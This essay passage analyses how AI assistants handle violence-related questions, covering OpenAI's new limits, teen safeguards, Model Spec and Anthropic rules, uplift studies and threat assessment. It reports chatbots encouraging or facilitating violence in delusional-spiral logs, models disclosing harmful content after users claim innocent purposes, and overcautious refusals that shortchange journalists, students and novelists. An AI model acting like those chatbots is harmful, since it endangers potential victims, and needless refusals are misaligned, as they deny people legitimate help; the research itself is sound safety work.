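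Of all the new limits, this one affects the most people with innocent reasons for asking. A journalist checking a chronology, a student writing about a massacre and a survivor trying to understand what happened will all get less than they asked for, even if they explain why they are asking. The limit could also affect the thriller viewer if the film is based on a real attack. Its scope depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "past mass attacks", which may or may not include a wartime massacre or a plot that failed a century ago.

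Under a further rule, if a user's recent conversations show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT should be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. The reasoning is that a question that would be harmless from most people may be a sign of danger after a week of threats. Users who are only curious should notice no change, but an angry employee may get more guarded answers after one violent outburst, without knowing why. Bot Mutiny points out that the company does not define warning signs and says it is still working out how to recognize them reliably. Until it can, the rule will miss some dangerous people and restrict some who were only venting.

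OpenAI plans to end chats that fixate on violence and to pause accounts after several such chats. This plan is separate from its bans on users who break its rules on violent activity. The company says it is working with specialists in mental health and violence prevention on automated ways to step in earlier.

Ending the chat could interrupt someone who keeps going over a revenge fantasy, whereas withholding facts would not. Straight Arrow interviewed the researcher Luria about a related problem, chatbots that draw people into "rabbit holes" by offering more help or suggestions at every turn. Luria recommended letting people pause and giving them more opportunities to stop, as "more natural ways out of the conversation". An automatic ending is much more abrupt.

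Ending a chat abruptly could harm someone like the angry employee, because the assistant loses the chance to suggest a friend, a doctor or a helpline. Claude often included such resources in its refusals during the *Killer Apps* tests, according to ASIS International, which shows that an assistant can decline to help with violence without breaking off contact. An automated system might also mistake a novelist who spends months writing from a murderer's point of view for someone fixated on violence. How often these mistakes occur will depend on how much repetition counts as fixation, how many ended chats lead to a pause and how long a pause lasts.

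### Stricter limits for teenagers

OpenAI places its tightest limits on teenagers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's rules already barred help with planning or carrying out violence, and restricted help that could let teenagers find or obtain weapons. The October announcement extends those restrictions to practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even when a question gives no sign of violent intent. OpenAI is also working to apply its stricter limits for worrying conversations to anyone it predicts is under 18, whatever their chats contain. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm violence, look for support and get help approaching a trusted adult.

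These limits extend an approach that OpenAI adopted in December 2025. Its rules for users aged 13 to 17 required its models to avoid even non-graphic violent roleplay, Fox News reported. The models also had to put safety ahead of a teenager's autonomy when there was a risk of harm, and could not help teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from their parents. In line with the refusers' argument about unverifiable stories, the restrictions hold even when the user presents a request as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational", according to CDO Magazine.

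There are reasons to accept this restriction for teenagers but not for adults. The Zurich research found that violent thoughts often fade within a few years, so a delay may outlast them. Teenagers also lose less from the restriction, since few of them guard buildings or plan security for festivals. Parents and teachers can answer school questions that an assistant will not, and societies already keep some things from children that they allow adults.

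The same research can support the opposite conclusion. Most teenagers with violent thoughts are harmless, and a refusal might teach a bullied boy to keep quiet about what has happened to him. OpenAI tries to avoid this by having ChatGPT remain open to conversations about support, so the tone of its replies matters at least as much as the facts it leaves out.

Any rule for teenagers also depends on knowing who they are. OpenAI's system predicts age from signals such as account age, hours of activity, topics discussed and the age a user gives. Adults mistakenly placed in the teenage version can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, examined the opposite mistake. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version,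 even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who lies about their age at registration might therefore never be placed under the stricter limits.

The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. That could explain why newly linked parents received no alerts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the tests, but it does not obviously explain why the product failed to recognize a 13-year-old. OpenAI said later in October that it had strengthened age prediction, so the system may now do better.

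Better age prediction reduces privacy, because OpenAI has to examine how people use ChatGPT to guess their age. Tech Policy Press has questioned the common assumption that teenagers' safety and privacy must always conflict, while noting that people have used child safety as a pretext for weakening privacy. Parental alerts raise a similar problem. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI presents this as a compromise that informs parents of something serious while respecting the teenager's privacy. It consulted Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, on the design. Alerts for temporary pauses were still in development in October. Parents would receive these on weaker evidence, perhaps because a teenager had kept asking about a violent film.

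### What has taken effect

OpenAI said on 30 October that the new safeguards would begin to appear "in the next few weeks", but it gave no individual dates. On that schedule, some should have reached users by early December 2026. Age prediction and the alerts for deactivated accounts were already running at the time of the announcement. OpenAI's new general *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, but they set out what users may do with the company's products and do not show that ChatGPT has begun to answer differently.

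The first public evidence may come from a Community Safety Report, which OpenAI has promised for early 2027 and every six months after that. The first report should cover the second half of 2026, include anonymized examples and discuss how effective the safeguards have been. However, Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing the number of chats it ends automatically, the number of accounts it bans or the error rate of its age predictions. Without figures like these, outsiders will struggle to tell how many of the people it cuts off were harmless.

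## The case for discussing in general terms and withholding working detail

People who hold the third view want the assistant to explain the subject to anyone who asks but leave out working detail. They reason that the assistant can check its own answer before sending it, even though it can't check whether someone asking about blackouts has really just watched a thriller.

Under this rule, users gain nothing by lying about their purpose, because a novelist and a would-be attacker posing as one get the same reply. The assistant also doesn't need to accuse anybody. Outsiders can check a reply by asking a specialist whether it would help an attacker. Checking a guess about a stranger's intentions is much harder, because it means finding out what the stranger went on to do.

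### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to this view. The October 2025 edition bars models from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illegal or could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, models should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or "strategic insights". For an illegal drug, they may describe the dangers, the law and the general chemistry, but not amounts, temperatures or timings. The rule applies even when the purpose is historical or educational, and neither users nor developers can turn it off.

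The same edition tells models to assume good faith. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally help. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Such a question would achieve little anyway, since a person with something to hide would lie. An assistant could still ask the thriller viewer which film prompted the question, but only to make the answer more useful.

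Stated intent matters, as two of OpenAI's examples show. One user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should do the simple calculation and add a short safety note. Another wants the same figure to buy enough explosives, and the model should decline, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. OpenAI also marks a reply as wrong if it declines to help with the bomb and then gives the volume of the sphere anyway.

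Under the Spec, therefore, the content of an answer sets an upper limit on what anyone can be told. A declared wish to do harm lowers that limit, but an innocent explanation never raises it. This is sensible because a would-be attacker has a reason to pose as a novelist, while hardly anyone has a reason to falsely claim they want to do harm. However, someone who is joking or venting may sound like an attacker and get less information as a result.

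OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety applies the same approach to violence. The company trains its models to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence". It tries to allow neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, and says the model can omit operational instructions when answering. The word "meaningfully" is important because almost any fact about a power grid might help a saboteur slightly.

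OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026. The new edition is organized around five values, including harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value combines firm safety boundaries with attention to the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the red lines unchanged and judged the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

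Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious gap for a rule about general terms, because the main difficulty is deciding what counts as general. Another limitation is that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

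### Three levels of detail

An assistant could answer the thriller viewer's question about the power grid at three levels of detail.

| Level | What the answer covers | Who might want it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Why such attacks are rare, why one fault seldom blacks out a city, and how crews restore supply | Film-goers and people frightened by the news | Almost nothing |
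| Classes of weakness | Broad kinds of trouble that public reports discuss, such as storms, ageing equipment, human error and deliberate damage, and how operators prepare for them | Students, journalists, novelists and people who plan security | Little, unless the answer picks out the most promising |
| Working detail | Particular sites, equipment, methods and timing | A few specialists, who can often get it through their work | Practical help |

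The general explanation answers most of what the viewer asked. It can be long and technically interesting, because whether an answer is general depends on what a reader could do with it, not on its length. An assistant could spend several paragraphs on how engineers bring a network back in stages without helping anyone damage it.

At the second level, the same information can both protect people and help those who would hurt them. OpenAI acknowledged this in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version of its rules, with the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could learn something from the answer too, but the shopkeeper can't protect the shop without knowing what to look for. Most supporters of the third view would allow the equivalent answer about blackouts, especially if it covers precautions as fully as weaknesses.

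Supporters of this approach would withhold working detail from everyone, including honest people. This probably affects a novelist least, because few readers can tell whether the technical steps in a scene are right, and a convincing scene depends more on what the characters notice and fear. The rule is a bigger problem for a freelance consultant who has to assess a real building. An assistant can still help the consultant draw up general precautions, but it can't help work out how somebody might defeat them.

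The levels also help explain why a partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. The inequality for deciding when to refuse compared the harm an answer might enable with the harm of refusing harmless people, and an assistant can apply it to each part of an answer separately. The general explanation is useful to almost everyone who asks and adds almost nothing to an attacker's chances. Few of the people asking have a use for working detail, which could improve an attacker's chances considerably. Withholding only the working detail therefore prevents most of the harm while still giving most harmless people a useful answer.

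Deciding where the second level ends is harder. One rough test is whether the answer would be equally true of any power network. If it is true only of a particular installation, it is probably working detail. This test fails for methods, since instructions for making a weapon are the same everywhere, so the assistant also has to consider whether a reader could follow the answer step by step. An answer can pass both tests and still be risky if an attacker could learn from it which of many general weaknesses to concentrate on.

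### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave names to these different dangers. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types are especially useful here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon.
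- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already public.

Withholding working detail mainly addresses data hazards. The idea of blacking out a city is well known, and the film has already shown it to its audience, so an assistant adds little by discussing it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, similarly said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, but that the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

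Attention hazards are a bigger problem for the third view, because an answer can create one without including any technical detail. Bostrom pointed out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work, and anyone who identifies the best ones shortens that search. An assistant does little harm by describing five kinds of weakness, but it helps an attacker choose among them if it says which would cause the most damage for the least effort. OpenAI's 2025 rule against "strategic insights" seems to cover that kind of help.

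This also weakens the common defence that the information is already public. A fact may have been available for years in a long report that few people read, and an assistant that picks it out for a person with a grievance gives them something they might not have found themselves. Levitt defended his blog post by arguing that terrorists already spend their time thinking up plots. That argument is more persuasive for obvious ideas than for the less obvious ones an assistant could select from thousands of pages.

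Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An assistant that answers most questions openly and then becomes alarmed at one may create the same interest. It could instead say early on that it will discuss the whole subject only in general terms, which is honest about the omission without indicating which missing fact matters most.

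Bostrom's paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are. It can help an assistant recognize what kind of risk an answer carries, but not how large that risk is.

### Why the line moves with severity

The acceptable level of detail depends on how many people an attack could kill. Suppose an answer raises a dangerous person's chance of success by one in 100,000. If the attack would kill ten people, the answer causes an average of 0.0001 deaths for each dangerous person who reads it. If the attack would kill 100,000, the average is one death. The same amount of help is therefore negligible in the first case but unacceptable in the second.

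In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred detailed, actionable steps for most harmful activities, but for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it barred "any steps" towards creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying them. For these weapons, OpenAI's rule also excludes a rough outline that might be acceptable for a lesser danger. The model can still give basic facts. In OpenAI's examples, it confirms that the Ebola virus is on a US government list of regulated pathogens, but refuses to explain how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous agent into a larger one.

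Idea hazards are also more serious at this end of the scale. Bostrom's example was the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Few people are that well prepared, but with weapons of this kind even one could be too many. Discussing blackouts in general terms is much less risky. But a long blackout could still kill people, so an assistant should be more careful about a real power network than about a shop's display cabinets.

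### How much answers actually help

Withholding detail achieves little if an assistant's answers give attackers almost no help, and if they help a great deal, even general answers may reveal too much. The best available evidence on how much they help comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

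The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The comparison is a good measure of uplift because it shows what the models added to resources people already had.

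Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). But the models may have helped with parts of the work. In a task that involved growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people with models than without completed the step.

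Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

How participants used the models gives some support to withholding steps. They obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most. They had more trouble with a task that required correct genetic sequences and materials, because the models often got these wrong. Practical skill also mattered, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial had no group that received only general answers, so it can't show how much of the benefit would disappear if a model withheld the steps.

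The trial used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, which may make fewer of the mistakes that hindered participants. The trial offers weak reassurance about the models people use in December 2026.

It is an even weaker guide to shootings, stabbings, bombings or sabotage, which it did not cover. *Killer Apps* did cover conventional attacks, but it measured how often chatbots gave help, not whether the help made anyone more capable. Neither study can provide the figure required in the inequality for a conventional attack, which is the increase in a dangerous person's chance of carrying one out.

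The biology result could overstate or understate how much an assistant would help someone planning a conventional attack. Many conventional attacks require less skill than laboratory work, so there may be less for an assistant to teach. But the participants often failed because the procedures were hard to carry out even with advice, and a person planning a simpler attack might face fewer such obstacles. Help with choosing a target might also matter more than technical knowledge. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt real attacks. They could have experts compare written plans, but a better plan doesn't prove that someone could carry it out. According to Hong and colleagues, most earlier public studies of uplift in biology had the same weakness, because they tested planning and finding information.

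### Harmless pieces in a long conversation

A user could ask fifty questions that each warrant a general answer, and the combined answers could be much more useful than any one alone. An assistant that considers only its next reply would miss this.

Supporters of the third view can extend the inspection to everything the assistant has said so far. Before answering again, the assistant would consider whether it would give the user all of its answers as one document. This is still a judgment about content, and it doesn't require guessing who the user is. The number of answers matters less than what they amount to together. A student might spend a month learning how power networks work and finish with the equivalent of a textbook, while a conversation that keeps narrowing towards one installation, or towards the order in which things would have to happen, is closer to a plan.

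The 2025 Model Spec applies a similar principle to text that users supply. A model may translate or summarize dangerous material that a user pastes in, because the user already has it. But it may not correct instructions for doing harm or fill in their missing parts, because it should not provide the piece that makes the rest usable.

However, an assistant can only add up the answers it can see. OpenAI noted in the same edition that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system keeps only the newest and most relevant parts. A user who returns every night may also start a new chat each time. The October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on using memories and earlier conversations as context, which could help, although Newsroom America describes its purpose as understanding people's intentions and preferences. No assistant can add up answers that a person collected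 from several companies' products. The third view reduces this problem by keeping the most useful pieces out of every answer, but can't eliminate it.

### Encouragement without instructions

A general answer might also encourage a dangerous person without teaching them anything. Someone who has brooded over an attack for months may find it exciting to discuss the subject with an assistant that treats it as normal. Uplift trials measure ability, so even a perfect one would not detect an increase in someone's desire to act.

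Bostrom named two of these effects. An evocation hazard arises when the way something is presented provokes harmful states of mind, as a vivid description might when a dry one would not. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as a bad role model. An assistant could therefore leave out every quantity and step and still do harm by describing an attacker as brilliant or a blackout as magnificent. OpenAI's October 2026 limits on describing past mass attacks, which Constantin reported, go beyond withholding instructions and may reduce some of this risk.

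Supporters of the third view can reply that a general answer need not be neutral about violence. A truthful account of blackouts includes the hospital patients who suffer and the crews who restore power, and it can make the fantasy less attractive. The 2025 Model Spec similarly recommends that the model try to calm the situation and discourage involvement, without lecturing, when users seem vulnerable to extremism. A refusal might encourage some people by making the subject seem more powerful or confirming that nobody will talk to them.

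This reply is reasonable, but it changes the rule, because an assistant that adjusts its tone for a vulnerable user is judging the person as well as the answer. It has to judge the person when the user asks for no information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes only that they want to shoot someone. The preferred reply offers help and suggests talking to someone they trust or seeking professional support, and OpenAI considers a bare refusal slightly worse. A rule about content doesn't help the assistant decide what to say to that user, or to the angry employee who writes about a manager in violent words, because there is no working detail to withhold from either of them.

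## The case for judging by signs about the person

People who hold the fourth view think the assistant should consider the person as well as the question. It should discuss blackouts freely with the film-goer, but more carefully with someone who has just named an installation or described a plan for revenge. Similarly, a shopkeeper sells kitchen knives to most customers but refuses one who says he wants to stab someone.

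### How Anthropic asks Claude to reason

Anthropic adopted much of this view in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training. Azar also reported that it moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* objects that the document describes Claude in human terms, as something that can care, feel and understand. The reasoning about harm doesn't depend on that description, because it only requires the assistant to estimate who sends a message and compare possible replies.

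Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given setting, and to choose the reply that would be the best policy for all of them.

The more severe the possible harm, the fewer dangerous senders it takes to justify a refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others, and to help with other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage or the answer is so useful to everyone else. Claude should also consider whether the harm would be reversible and how much its answer adds to what is freely available.

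When someone says they intend harm, Claude may have to refuse help it would otherwise give. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not if the person says the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal her money. Claude can also stay wary for the rest of that conversation.

Anthropic also allows a plausible reason for asking to make Claude more willing to help. If the reason is false, much of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the person who lied. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, by contrast, never lets an innocent explanation raise the limit on what a user can learn. Anthropic's approach is better for the freelance security consultant, but it also gives people a reason to lie.

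### A thousand people ask about the power grid

Suppose a thousand people send the thriller viewer's opening question, and a few of them go on to name a real installation and a date. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Who is asking | Senders of the opening question | Chance of then naming a real installation and a date | Share of every 1,000 people who do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious people | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | About 350 |
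| Novelists, students and people who work in security | 80 | 1 in 100 | About 310 |
| People who are angry, joking or frightened but intend no harm | 19 | 1 in 50 | About 150 |
| People who intend harm | 1 | 1 in 2 | About 190 |

For the opening question, a general explanation is clearly the best policy. It gives 999 people most of what they wanted and the one dangerous person almost nothing. A refusal would let down the 999 and might make the other spend a few minutes with a search engine. Even a stern warning at the end would be a mistake, since it would be aimed at one reader in a thousand.

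Once a user names an installation and a date, the chance that they intend harm rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in five. The assistant should then stop discussing anything relevant to that site. But most of these users are still harmless, so it should word its reply so that an innocent novelist wouldn't feel accused.

The result is sensitive to the guesses. If novelists, students and security workers named real places ten times as often, only about one in 20 of the users who named one would be dangerous. If one in a million people who sent the opening message intended harm, rather than one in a thousand, the figure would be about one in 4,000. The assistant should withhold help even then, because hardly any of the 4,000 need to know a real site's weak points, and the dangerous one might use them to kill people. But calling the police about all 4,000 would be very hard to justify.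 The guesses therefore make little difference to how the assistant should reply, but they do affect what the company should do afterwards.

### Replies to the four users

The curious user should get an interested answer. The assistant can explain how engineers restart a network and what the film got wrong, without asking for a reason or adding a safety notice.

The assistant should respond to the employee's anger before offering any information. It might say that the week sounds awful and ask what happened. One open question is enough, because several would feel like an interrogation. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but "what happened?" is not a test the user has to pass. Users interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted a chance to clarify before a chatbot refused. One of the professionals, discussing a person who had asked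 a chatbot where to find an illegal drug, said she would have asked what the person was seeking from it.

An assistant's sympathy can go wrong if it extends from a user's feelings to the act the user describes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to simulated users in a suicidal crisis, describes some harmful replies that were warm and others that were hostile and shaming. An assistant can agree that a manager behaved badly and that the user's anger is understandable, while making clear that hurting the manager would be wrong.

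If a user names an installation and a date, the assistant should say plainly what has changed. It could explain that it was happy to discuss blackouts in general, but won't help with anything connected to the real place and date the user has now mentioned. It could then ask whether the user is thinking of hurting anyone and suggest someone to talk to, or the emergency services if people are in immediate danger. If the user explains that it's for a novel, they can return to the general subject and invent a power station for the plot, but the assistant still shouldn't discuss the real one.

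Being direct also avoids a problem with gentler refusals. One user told Tang and colleagues that she preferred an obvious refusal to a soft change of subject, because then she at least knew that something she had said had triggered it.

When a user returns to the subject every night, the assistant can mention the repetition and ask why they keep coming back. A disaster-film fan can answer easily, and the conversation can carry on. If the user says they can't stop thinking about it, the assistant has a reason to talk about that preoccupation instead of the grid.

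All of this requires an assistant to adjust its reply to something the user said earlier, and some evidence suggests that current models can. *DailySafe* (2026) took 60 everyday safety cases and edited one earlier message in each, so that a danger either remained or disappeared but the final request stayed the same. In one case, a driver wants to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance in a vehicle that is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. When GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had intervened in the dangerous version, they went ahead with the request in the safe one about 70% to 83% of the time. They still failed to go ahead in 15% to 29% of all safe trials. Judging a stranger's motives is also much harder than judging the height of a vehicle.

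### Why accusations and scripted referrals can fail

An accusation is most likely to be wrong when the assistant reacts to a word rather than to what the person meant. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. She found its attempts to redirect her insulting. The film-goer would probably feel the same if the assistant said it couldn't help with terrorism.

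A scripted hotline message can fail for different reasons. One user avoided the American crisis line 988 because she feared losing her privacy and getting an unnecessary visit from the police. Another, told to see a doctor, felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could call one. A professional said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". A suicide hotline may also seem irrelevant to someone who is furious with a manager and isn't thinking of harming themselves.

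Some of the professionals suggested better ways to refer people to human help. An assistant could acknowledge the feeling first, look for services near the user, or offer two helplines and ask which one they would be more likely to use. Having a choice reminds people that they have some control. But the rest of the reply has to support the referral. In one of the simulated suicidal crises, Grok gave crisis lines but validated the suicidal thoughts in the same reply.

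### What chatbots did when users voiced violent thoughts

In real conversations, chatbots have sometimes given much worse replies than this view recommends. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

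An AI model searched the logs for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others and flagged 133. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 82. The team then looked at what the chatbot said within the next three messages, and did the same for 69 messages about suicide or self-harm.

| What the chatbot did | After violent thoughts | After thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|
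| Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the act | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The chatbots acknowledged users' feelings about equally often in conversations about violence and self-harm, but were far less likely to discourage violence. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge afterwards, take revenge with her beside him. It gave him no usable detail about how to carry out an attack, so a rule that restricts only such detail would not have ruled out the reply.

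These percentages are rough. One sentence in the results puts encouragement of violence at 17%, although the introduction and the chart both give a third. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more of the violent messages, so the results may largely describe how chatbots treated two people. The AI model that labelled the replies was also unreliable on violence. Human raters agreed with it on only three of ten replies it had marked as encouraging violence and three of ten it had marked as discouraging it, so the true rates could be much lower. The participants had all had harmful experiences, so the figures can't be applied to ordinary users.

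*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up study, tested newer models by replaying excerpts from the logs and having each model write the next reply. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence in 51% of its replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 16%, compared with 19% for the original chatbots. On a separate set of excerpts, GPT-5.4 encouraged violence in fewer than 1% of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 6% and Grok 4.20 in about 15%.

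The excerpts on violence came from only four users. The researchers also scored replies to every message in an excerpt, including messages that expressed no violent thought, so even an excellent assistant might score well below 100% for discouragement. Developers have since released newer models. Still, Claude's result contrasts with *Killer Apps*, where it discouraged users in 76% of replies, though the versions and scoring differed. An assistant that recognizes a supposed teenager's warning signs in a short test may not respond as well in the middle of a long and emotional conversation. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, which is worrying for a view that relies on the assistant's judgment as a conversation develops.

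### Faked and hidden signs

A would-be attacker can claim to be a novelist, or avoid saying anything alarming. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a claimed purpose changes what models say. It tested 14 models in simulated conversations built around 398 requests that sounded harmful but had innocent purposes. In their first replies, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. When the user clarified the purpose in later messages, they supplied between 37% and 75%.

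The explanations also led every model to give more harmful replies. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations give a model more chances to say something harmful, which probably accounts for some of the increase. All the simulated users were innocent, but a liar could have typed the same words and received the same answers.

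The large differences between models suggest that developers can limit this drawback without making an assistant ignore explanations. The best protection is to combine this view with a limit on working detail. An explanation can then change the assistant's tone, its examples and how long it spends on the subject, but never lead it to reveal the weak points of a real site. Someone who hides all signs of intent gets only what the film-goer gets. However, the honest consultant loses most of the benefit of Anthropic's more generous approach.

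Hidden signs are a bigger problem for judging the person than for limiting the answer, because an assistant sees only what the user types. Professional threat assessors look for warning behaviours, which are changes in conduct they associate with a move towards violence, and can ask a person's family and colleagues about them. A calm conversation with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that someone is safe, and judging by signs works best for responding to people who do reveal them.

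### Dialect, diagnosis and politics

An assistant that judges people may judge some groups more harshly. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. The difference shrank to 0.6 percentage points when the request was in African American Vernacular English instead. On political prompts, the refusal risk similarly fell from 8.2% to almost zero when the instruction was in dialect. Dialect seems to have made the models less cautious. If a warning sign is easier to miss in one dialect than in another, the people it should protect are worse off.

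Some models react to identity even when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, refused to respond when a writer said Judaism was their heritage and identity. Neither study measured how models judge violent intent, so they show that this kind of bias is possible but not how large it would be here.

There is less evidence about diagnosis, but possible mistakes are easy to imagine. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them, and an assistant might mistake a frightened description of those thoughts for a confession. It might also mistake an autistic person's intense interest in power networks for a fixation. Politics creates a similar risk, because anger about a cause can sound more threatening to someone who opposes it.

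Developers can reduce the problem by telling the assistant to respond to what a person says they want to do and never to who they are. They can test whether it does so with matched pairs of messages that differ only in dialect, diagnosis or political cause. This approach should work fairly well for a named site and a date, which mean much the same in any dialect. It will work less well for venting, because people express anger in very different ways. An assistant should therefore respond to angry language with a question before it withholds anything, so that a mistake does the user little harm.

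### Users who feel watched

Being judged can be unpleasant even when the judgment is correct. If an assistant remarks that a user has raised the subject five nights in a row, the user may wonder who else has noticed. Tang and colleagues interviewed a man who wondered the same thing after a harmless remark about alcohol.

Some of the professionals in that study suggested explaining the limits of confidentiality before a conversation becomes personal. One tells all her patients at the start that she may have to act if she believes they are about to kill themselves. A company could tell users that staff may read conversations its systems flag, and explain when it contacts the police. An assistant shouldn't promise confidentiality it can't provide.

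This kind of honesty will make some people say less. A would-be attacker may become more careful, and an angry employee may not mention the manager, so the assistant loses the chance to calm things down. If a company keeps records of earlier chats that help it notice the nightly visitor, those records will also cover the disaster-film fan, who may reasonably object even if the assistant raises the subject kindly.

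## How threat assessors tell venting from intent

Threat assessors work for police forces, schools, employers and security services. When somebody's words or conduct cause alarm, assessors try to find out whether that person is moving towards violence. Most of the people they assess never attack anyone, so much of the job is recognizing anger, jokes and bravado.

### Making a threat and posing one

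*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat, which is saying that one will do harm, from posing a threat, which is being on the way to doing it. The US Secret Service built the practice of threat assessment on this distinction. The angry employee may have made a threat without posing one. A saboteur who asked the film-goer's question in the same words would pose a threat, even though he had not said he would harm anyone.

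The main evidence comes from a Secret Service study of everyone known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) counts 83 such people and 74 incidents. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had directly threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency of the threat. But two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

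These figures do not show that threats are harmless. As Fein and Vossekuil point out, a prompt response may have stopped some people who made threats, and those people would be missing from a study of attackers. The targets were also famous, and someone who wants to hurt a manager or a former partner has far more opportunity to threaten them in person.

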